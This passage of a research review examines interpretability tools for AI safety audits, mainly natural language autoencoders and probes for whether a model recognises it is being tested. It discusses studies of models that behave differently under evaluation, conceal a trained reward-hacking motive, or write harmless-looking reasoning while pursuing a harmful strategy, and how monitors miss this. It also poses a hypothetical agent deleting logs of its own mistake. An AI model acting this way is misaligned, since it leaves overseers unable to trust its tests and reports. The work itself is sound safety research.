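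Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the measure was positive for 16% of conversations in a test of destructive coding, though Claude had not mentioned a test in any of them. It was positive for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and for under 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure moves when it should:

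- They compared tests with real use. The measure was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, in 7 of which the model never mentioned being tested.
- They added a vector to the activations to make the model more or less aware of being tested. The measure rose and fell accordingly.
- They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, but several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

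Counting a conversation as aware after one positive description out of 50 makes false positives likely. If one description in a thousand were wrongly positive, and the errors were independent, about 5% of conversations would be misclassified. The researchers took the 5% threshold from 50 conversations in which Anthropic's staff had used Claude to write code. Two of them (4%) were positive, and both were about designing tests. With only 50 conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a score of 6% or 8% is weak evidence of awareness. The 26% for SWE-bench Verified is much stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise against reading the measure as the strength of the model's belief.

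The tool also missed some suspicions that the model had put into words. In a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the tool's measure of suspicion was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it suspected a test. The tool's descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even at positions next to such a statement, so the model's written report was the better source in this test.

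Šekrst and Geld object that these checks show only that some state differs between tests and real use. A state that represents artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would respond to the same changes. The examples partly support this objection. One description was counted as aware even though it noted only that the text was consistent with the format of SWE-bench tasks, and a network could represent that format without representing that it is being tested.

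Adding a vector avoids part of the objection. The researchers made their vectors by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a similar prompt that didn't, so the prompts differed mainly in that statement and not in the format of the task. But a vector made from statements about testing might lead the verbaliser to mention tests whether or not it changes the model's beliefs.

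### Invented details

In the rhyming example, the description included phrases that appeared nowhere in the prompt. To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model break descriptions into individual claims about the text and judge each one. Claims about the theme were correct more often than claims about details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post from a research training programme, gives the figures as 64% correct for themes, 28% for named people, places and things, and 24% for other details.

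Most of the false claims were related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for recurring themes and give little weight to a detail that appears once.

Readers can catch an invented detail by checking the original text, but they have no such record for claims about what the model was planning or why it chose an answer. The 64% and 24% therefore don't measure how often those claims are true. The only reason to assume a similar rate would be that the same verbaliser writes both kinds of claim.

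### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can score well without accurately describing what the activation does in the network, because it only has to identify the activation for the reconstructor to rebuild.

They give the example of a description with two parts: the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to locate the activation. If so, the score would not change if the second part were deleted or replaced with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, provided the new wording did not shift the vector. A description could therefore score well and still be wrong about what the model is doing.

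Two descriptions can be true of the same thing but differ in what they explain. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first explains how the model got from the question to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only Texas from each would give them the same score. In practice the activation contains much more than Texas, so the scores would differ somewhat, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge.

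Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and that deleting a false claim related to the text does more harm than deleting an unrelated false one. The first result seems to show that the score is sensitive to truth, but Šekrst and Geld take the second as a sign that it measures closeness to the subject, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call both trends noisy and the reconstructor a weak check on any single claim.

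Šekrst and Geld also object to the advice to treat descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. Such confirmation is possible for rhymes and rigged calculators, but developers most want to use the tool to detect hidden aims and deception, and there is no independent record of the truth about these when a model is in real use.

### Tests of the argument

Two experiments support the claim that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor of one released system in place of a human reader to choose which of several descriptions best matched an activation. It chose correctly all 320 times when the alternatives described activations from other conversations. When the alternative differed from the original in a single false claim, it chose the original only 60.2% of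 the time, about 1.5 standard errors above chance (standard error 6.7 points).

The stand-in had an advantage over any human reader because it could compare the descriptions with the activation itself. But there were only 35 close comparisons. Denamganaï also took the verbaliser's own description as the true one. Such descriptions often contain errors, so in some cases both alternatives may have been false.

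In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions of the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and replaced each with a different one. The reconstruction of the activation got noticeably worse for only about 2% of these replacements. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound because the method isn't very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test on individual claims misses as often, the true figure would be nearer 7%.

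Part of the reason is that the activations mostly lack the details. Probes that Dingeto trained on the same activations recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject. A verbaliser that has learned to write specific details will produce them even from a vector that contains mostly the gist.

A verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a private code, using wording to convey things that no human reader would guess. This happened in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs on small artificial data sets. The evidence from full-sized models is more reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction, and Denamganaï found that having another model rewrite them also had very little effect.

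### The case for the descriptions

The interventions by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are a good reply because they test a description against the model's behavior, not just against the reconstructor. In their best example, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its internal states did mention it.

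The researchers edited the descriptions so that "reward" became "penalty", turned the change into a vector as they had with the rabbit and the mouse, and added it to the activation at the end of the hidden instruction. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The edit in the rhyming case might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, but this edit didn't contain the answer, so the model must have used the changed reward to choose a different number. This result is hard to explain if the description only identified the activation and had nothing to do with its role.

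Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector may act like a new instruction that even numbers earn a penalty. The result would then show that the state is connected to the choice, but not that the state is a belief. This seems right, but the connection is much of what an auditor needs. An auditor can ask whether the promised reward influenced the answer without deciding whether the state is a belief.

A more serious gap is that the edit might succeed even if the original description was wrong. The researchers made the vector by running two pieces of text through the reconstructor, so a successful edit shows that the reconstructor can turn words about penalties into an effective vector. One could test this by writing a false description by hand, mentioning a reward the prompt never offered, and then making the same edit. If the resulting vector steered the model equally well, success with the genuine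 description would be poor evidence that the description was true. The effect is also fragile, since it depended on small details of the prompt and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

Their other main evidence comes from a test in which the right answer was known in advance. Anthropic's researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed errors in the system that scored its replies, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. A language model acting as an automated auditor then tried to find the underlying motive without seeing the training data. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the verbaliser's descriptions and under 3% of the time with other tools.

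The researchers had planted the motive, so they knew that the successful audits were right, but not whether the descriptions had got the motive from the activations. They had made the verbaliser by copying the altered model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the scoring errors. The verbaliser could have drawn on that knowledge when it wrote about a recipe with chocolate in it. An auditor benefits either way, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that the tool reads activations accurately.

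### When the decoder confabulates

The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes two systems trained on Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and the other starting from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. For a text about a Latin American textile workshop, one false guess was that the craft came from medieval Portuguese fishing villages. After full training, the ordinary system recovered 0.70 of the variance, and the one that started from false guesses recovered 0.68. But a language model, again serving as judge, rated 7.6% of the ordinary system's claims as true, compared with only 0.7% of the other's.

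The training was good at removing words that took up space without helping the reconstructor. When the researchers had the verbaliser end every description by calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. False claims survived when they helped to identify the activation. Claude had usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to make everything else up, and a description of that word accounts for most of the reconstruction quality. A system trained only on the final paragraph of the guesses reached 0.67.

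Both systems were small and had little training data, and the 7.6% is far below the accuracy of the Claude system on themes. The researchers' results also differ from Anthropic's on whether training makes the problem worse. The share of true claims in their ordinary system fell from 21% to 7.6% during training, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, also found that unsupported details increased with training on three families of open models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the models' behaviour. Chen reduced the increase by scoring each description against the whole range of activations that would fit it, instead of a single one.

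A verbaliser describes another network's internal states in prose. Its errors are like those of a person who confabulates, except that the states aren't its own and sincerity hardly applies to it. It writes fluent accounts that suit the context and gives no sign of which parts it made up. An ordinary probe can output a wrong number, but it can't add a made-up motive. A verbaliser's account therefore needs checking too, even though the tool was built to check the other network's account of itself.

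Šekrst and Geld suggest using the reconstructor to test claims about what a state is for. A researcher changes only the clause that makes the claim and checks whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score gives that clause no support. If it does, the researcher can add the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's activations and compare its behaviour with what the clause predicts. They would label any clause that hasn't passed such a test a hypothesis and keep it out of the record of a safety audit.

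## Which lessons from the human cases carry over to trained networks

Researchers relied on a few practices to settle conflicts between what they measured in people and what those people reported. Each practice carries over to language models only where the reason it works in people still holds. Much of the recent evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

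### Planting the cause

The stocking and choice-blindness experiments worked because the experimenters arranged the cause themselves, so they knew the right answer without relying on a recording or the person's word. The same reasoning applies to networks and is easier to put into practice with them, as the experiments with hints and concept injection showed.

Recognition of a test is harder to plant. A sentence in the prompt could announce the test, but then anyone who read the prompt could give the right report. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, instead trained a model to signal its recognition with a section sign (§). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training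 removed most mentions of tests from the model's written reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. Anyone who knows what the sign means can then see whether the model took a given prompt for a test.

When an instruction told the model it belonged to this family, it added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and to 14.8% of its answers to real users' requests. When the instruction also said that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every data set. But the model produces the sign itself, so the sign is less secure than a vector that the experimenter adds. In two sets of tasks that require software tools, the sign appeared in at most 6.3% of answers, even when the instruction said that this was an evaluation.

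### Running the test where the state is absent

EEG recordings made without commands expose false positives, because any command-following detected in them must be an error. A probe that classes prompts as tests can be checked in the same way, by running it on prompts that are not tests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and users' chat messages, classed 98.8% of the questions as tests and none of the messages. When another model rewrote users' messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classed 94.5% of them as tests.

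When the training data included both formats for both purposes, the false-call rate fell to 7.2%. The new probe also recognised every item in a set of conversational test prompts, all of which the old one had missed. But it may have learned the style of the source, because these prompts were opening lines of dialogues from a test set, and such lines often contain nothing to show that they come from a test.

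The reason behind the practice holds only partly here. A rewritten message isn't a test, but a model could easily mistake it for one. The probe would then be right about how the model interpreted the prompt and wrong only about what the prompt was. Ordinary chats have the same problem, because some users are trying out tricks to get around a model's safety training. Devbunova's labels record where each prompt came from, but there is no record of what the model took it for.

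### Silence and denial

A patient who fails a command test may still be aware, and a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. The UK AI Security Institute asked two versions of Claude, after an interaction, whether it had been an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues report that the older Opus 4.5 detected evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 detected them 45.5% of the time. But the rate of mentioning an evaluation without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A developer who counted only these mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

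A "yes" to the later question also doesn't establish that the model recognised a test while working. The question prompts the model to look for signs of a test, so its answer may be a new judgement.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared probes with what models write. In six open models, a probe at the best layer could tell test prompts from users' messages with an AUC above 0.7. But when each model was given 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty, another language model found no sign that it suspected a test in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. The probe's score hardly predicted whether an output would show suspicion. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was lower than for a random direction.

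This is weaker evidence of a conflict than it sounds. All 1,000 prompts were tests and almost none of the outputs mentioned tests, so there was little variation for the probe to predict. Although the ordinary strength of the probe's direction doesn't predict what models write, adding that direction to the activations made the four models tried mention tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

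A patient's silence results from an injury, but a model's denial that it suspects a test is a statement, and training influences which statements a model tends to make. Researchers can measure how reliable such denials are by planting that suspicion in the model and counting how often the model still denies having it.

### Explaining the error

In the human cases, rejecting a source of evidence was more convincing when researchers could explain why it had gone wrong. For example, brain damage explains why people with Anton's syndrome insist that they can see. Researchers can often find a similar explanation for a probe's errors. Devbunova attributed a probe's errors to its reliance on format, and changing the training data removed most of the error.

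A model might deny something because its developers trained it to. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gives this explanation some support. Researchers rewarded a model for written reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, and the model learned to write harmless reasoning while it carried out a harmful strategy. But anyone can explain any denial this way, whether the denial is true or false, so the explanation needs evidence from the training history of the particular model.

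Heidari and colleagues had that history for Olmo 3, a family of models with public versions from each stage of training. In that family, training as an assistant did not suppress signs of suspicion, which appeared in under 1% of outputs from the versions trained only to predict text and in 2.5% to 6.1% of outputs from the later versions.

### What counts as a test

The same word may also refer to different things in a decoder's output and a speaker's report. Donnelly and colleagues sorted the original Qwen model's written suspicions into those that a prompt looked like a test question and those that somebody might be checking the model's conduct. The trained model's sign correlated with the first kind (0.42) and, if anything, slightly negatively with the second (−0.09). A probe that responds to exam-like questions could therefore indicate a test while the model truthfully denies that anyone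 is checking its conduct.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The best reached an AUC of 0.714. On prompts that varied format and purpose separately, two of the better models fell to chance, so they had been judging by format. The researchers also compared several measures of whether models detect a test, act on that recognition and can be steered by changes to their activations. Only one of the 15 correlations between these measures was reliable. Deciding whether a probe or a model is right about evaluation awareness therefore first requires knowing which of these things the probe measures and which the model is denying.

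### Brains and networks as subjects of measurement

| | Human brain | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Indirect, or limited to a few places | An exact copy of every activation |
| Repeating a trial | The person remembers the last trial and tires | Every run can start from the same state |
| Changing a state | Stimulation, drugs and injuries, all imprecise | Any activation, by any amount |
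| Reference group | Healthy volunteers with similar anatomy and mostly trusted reports | None |
| Words for inner states | Learned from people who could see what the speaker was reacting to | Learned from text, then reshaped by training |

Researchers can easily plant states in a network because they can copy and rerun it, but these experiments can still mislead. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers, and different explanations, for the same input, so researchers need many runs to estimate a rate. Barez and colleagues describe networks in which a second route takes over when researchers block the first, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the blocked state. And if an edit creates a state the model would never produce by itself, a changed answer may be a reaction to how unusual that state is.

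The missing reference group is the more serious difference. The tennis test relies on the supplementary motor area being in about the same place in everyone and on volunteers whose awareness nobody doubts. Networks have no common anatomy. In Heidari and colleagues' experiment, the probe for one model worked in the earliest layers and then fell to about chance, while the others worked best elsewhere. Versions of the same model are more alike. In Olmo 3, the probe's direction was almost identical at every stage after the first round of assistant training, with a similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 is identical. Its similarity to the direction in the text-only version was lower, at 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. A developer might therefore reuse a probe after light further training. The similarity doesn't show that the probe was right to begin with, since nobody has a group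 of models whose reports about tests are known to be true.

Donnelly and colleagues used their coded sign as a substitute for that group. They built three kinds of tool on the original Qwen model and tested whether each could predict the sign in the trained one. The best probe reached a median AUC of 0.66 across four data sets. The best readout of a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into words it makes the model more likely to produce, reached 0.72. An activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation, reached 0.63. These scores are the best of many variants, so chance may have inflated them. On one data set, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.97, so the tools' good scores there mean little.

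Methods that work on healthy volunteers often fail on patients, as the command tests did. Models with planted behaviours may likewise be unrepresentative of deployed models. Donnelly and colleagues consider their own test case easy because the cues are conspicuous and the sign of suspicion is almost an explicit statement. They expect hidden suspicion to be harder to find in a deployed model.

The tools may not be the only reason for the poor results, however. On Triggers, a set of prompts for studying evaluation awareness, the original model wrote about being checked in 27% of its outputs, while the trained model's sign appeared in only 4.8%. All three tools performed near chance on these prompts. They may have missed the model's suspicion, or the sign may not have appeared when the model was suspicious, and the experiment can't show which.

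Models also differ from people in how they learn to describe themselves. Someone learning the word "pain" has pains to apply it to, and other people can see an injury such as a grazed knee. A model learns the word from text alone, and then developers reward some self-descriptions over others. That training has large effects. DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason at length. In a study that Barez and colleagues cite, R1 mentioned a hint in the prompt 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the company's V3 model.

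### Whether models confabulate

Several authors use the human findings to interpret models' false explanations. Barez and colleagues discuss Nisbett and Wilson's experiments and the split-brain patients, but call the split-brain comparison speculative and don't claim that models think as people do. Šekrst (2026) makes a stronger comparison in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*. When a hint causes a model's answer but the model's written reasoning derives the answer without mentioning the hint, Šekrst considers the case structurally analogous to a split-brain patient, in whom one hemisphere acts and the other narrates.

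Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, likewise treats confabulation as a matter of function and makes no claim about experience. In one experiment, language models chose settings for a compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. Their choices often worked when their explanations were wrong, and the choices had a success rate 31 percentage points higher than the explanations. When the models chose settings for training another network, the explanations had the higher success rate, by 30 points.

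*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) makes the boldest version of the comparison, calling the parallel between models that invent facts and people with Korsakoff's syndrome "not metaphorical". People with this syndrome have severe memory loss and may fill the gaps with invented events. According to the paper, neither the patient nor the model can check its own output, so both need an outsider to do it. The comparison doesn't cover models that misdescribe their own workings. It also treats a model's fluency as the counterpart of a patient's belief in a false memory, although fluency and belief are different things.

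The split-brain comparison has a different weakness. The patient's speaking hemisphere couldn't have mentioned the snow because it had never received the picture. A hint in a prompt remains available while the model writes its reasoning, and attention heads can carry information from the hint to every word of it. A model that doesn't mention the hint is closer to the shoppers, who could see where the stockings lay but denied that position affected their choice.

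Sceptics doubt that a model's explanation is a self-report in any interesting sense. According to *From Plausible to Actionable*, a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process, so the explanation is unlikely to reflect introspection. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that the brain's mechanism is just as inaccessible to the process that generates a person's explanations. If this lack of access ruled out introspection in models, it would rule it out in people too. The sceptics' argument is also about explanations of how an answer came about, whereas concept injection suggests that some models have limited access to some of their current states.

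A model can usefully explain its decisions without access to the process that produced them. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models tried to edit an input so that their own decision would change, and larger models succeeded more often. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that models' explanations helped people predict what the models would do. A good general theory of how such decisions depend on the input would be enough to produce both results, just as outsiders could guess why readers had rated a job applicant as intelligent.

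The comparison with people is a good reminder that a fluent explanation may be false, but it doesn't explain well why a particular model's explanation is false. It also doesn't make false explanations from models acceptable. Barez and colleagues respond to the objection that people rationalise too by arguing that professionals' stated reasons can be checked against documents, that people don't normally learn to separate their thoughts from what they say, and that we may inspect a model's activations in ways that we may not inspect a person's mind.

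### A worked conflict between a probe and a denial

Suppose an assistant model working for a company has the chance to delete logs that record its own mistake, and leaves them alone. A probe indicates that the model represents the situation as a test, but when asked, the model answers that it believed the job was real. The evaluator needs to know whether it would also leave the logs alone in ordinary use. Except where a study is named, the numbers below are invented.

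The evaluator first checks the probe's label, because the probe's reading and the model's denial may not really conflict. She rewrites the request in other formats and runs the probe again. If it indicates a test for 19 of 20 form-like versions but only 2 of 20 chatty ones, it is responding to format and gives her no reason to doubt the denial. If the figures are 19 and 17, the reading holds up across formats, and she asks the model again in different words. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses 17 questions that ask directly about evaluation and 3 indirect ones, such as whether an interaction seems to have arisen naturally, because direct wording may lead a model to rely on keywords. If the model answers that the company's name looks made up, much of the disagreement was about the word "test".

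If the conflict remains, she measures how often the probe is wrong. She runs it on 1,000 real requests of the same kind, and it wrongly indicates a test for 40 of them (4%). When she plants the state, it indicates a test 70% of the time. Suppose that, before the reading, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the model suspected a test. By Bayes' rule, a reading that indicates a test raises this to 66%. If the false-call rate were 30% instead of 4%, the same reading would raise it only to 21%.

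She also measures how much evidence the model's denial provides. She adds the pattern for "test" to the activations, with nothing in the text to reveal the addition, and asks the model whether it suspects a test. Without the pattern, the model denies suspecting one 98% of the time. The table shows the chance that the model suspected a test, given both the probe's reading and the denial.

| | Model denies 90% of planted states | Model denies 20% of planted states |
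|---|---|---|
| Probe's false-call rate is 4% | 64% | 28% |
| Probe's false-call rate is 30% | 19% | 5% |

In the left-hand column, the denial hardly changes the probability, because the model would have denied the state either way. In the right-hand column, the denial lowers the probability substantially, by more than half with the better probe. The calculation assumes that the probe and the model make unrelated errors and that a planted state resembles the natural one.

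No tool that Donnelly and colleagues tested comes close to the better probe. If scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a tool with an AUC of 0.72 that detects 70% of suspicions would also have a false-call rate of about 39%. A positive reading would raise the probability of suspicion from 10% to about 17%, so the evaluator would learn little from a single reading.

She can still find out whether the state matters by removing the pattern and running the request again. Suppose that, in 500 runs of each kind, the model deletes the logs 10 times under ordinary conditions, 55 times with the pattern removed, and 11 times with a random pattern of the same size removed. The state then affects the model's behaviour, regardless of the model's answer, and she shouldn't treat its good behaviour in the test as typical. If the number of deletions doesn't change, either the model doesn't use the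 state here or another mechanism compensates for its removal. The model's denial might still be false, but she has less reason to worry about it.

Even a large change doesn't prove that the model suspected a test. Nayan and colleagues found that telling models a situation was real reduced their compliance with harmful requests by 5.8 percentage points on average, and telling them that a grader would assess the response reduced it by 4.8. Both statements seem to have made the models more careful. The pattern might represent caution, so the evaluator should check whether removing it also makes the model careless in tasks that nobody would mistake for a test.

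If the evidence still favours the probe, the researcher needs to explain the model's denial of suspicion. Suppose the model admits suspicion in 60% of runs when the prompt promises that nobody will act on its answer and in 5% of runs otherwise, while the probe's reading stays the same. Then the model has access to the state and is withholding it. If it denies suspicion in both conditions, it may lack access, which she could test by training it to report other planted states and asking again about suspicion. If the denial appeared only after a certain stage of training, that would suggest it came from what the developers rewarded at that stage. If she finds no explanation, she should be less confident that the denial is false.

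The evaluator may also decline to reach a verdict. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who would not issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because its output so often included suspicions that it was being tested. When the output instead contains a denial, the evaluator lacks this warning and would have to decide whether to reach a verdict based on the probe and on what happened when she removed the pattern.
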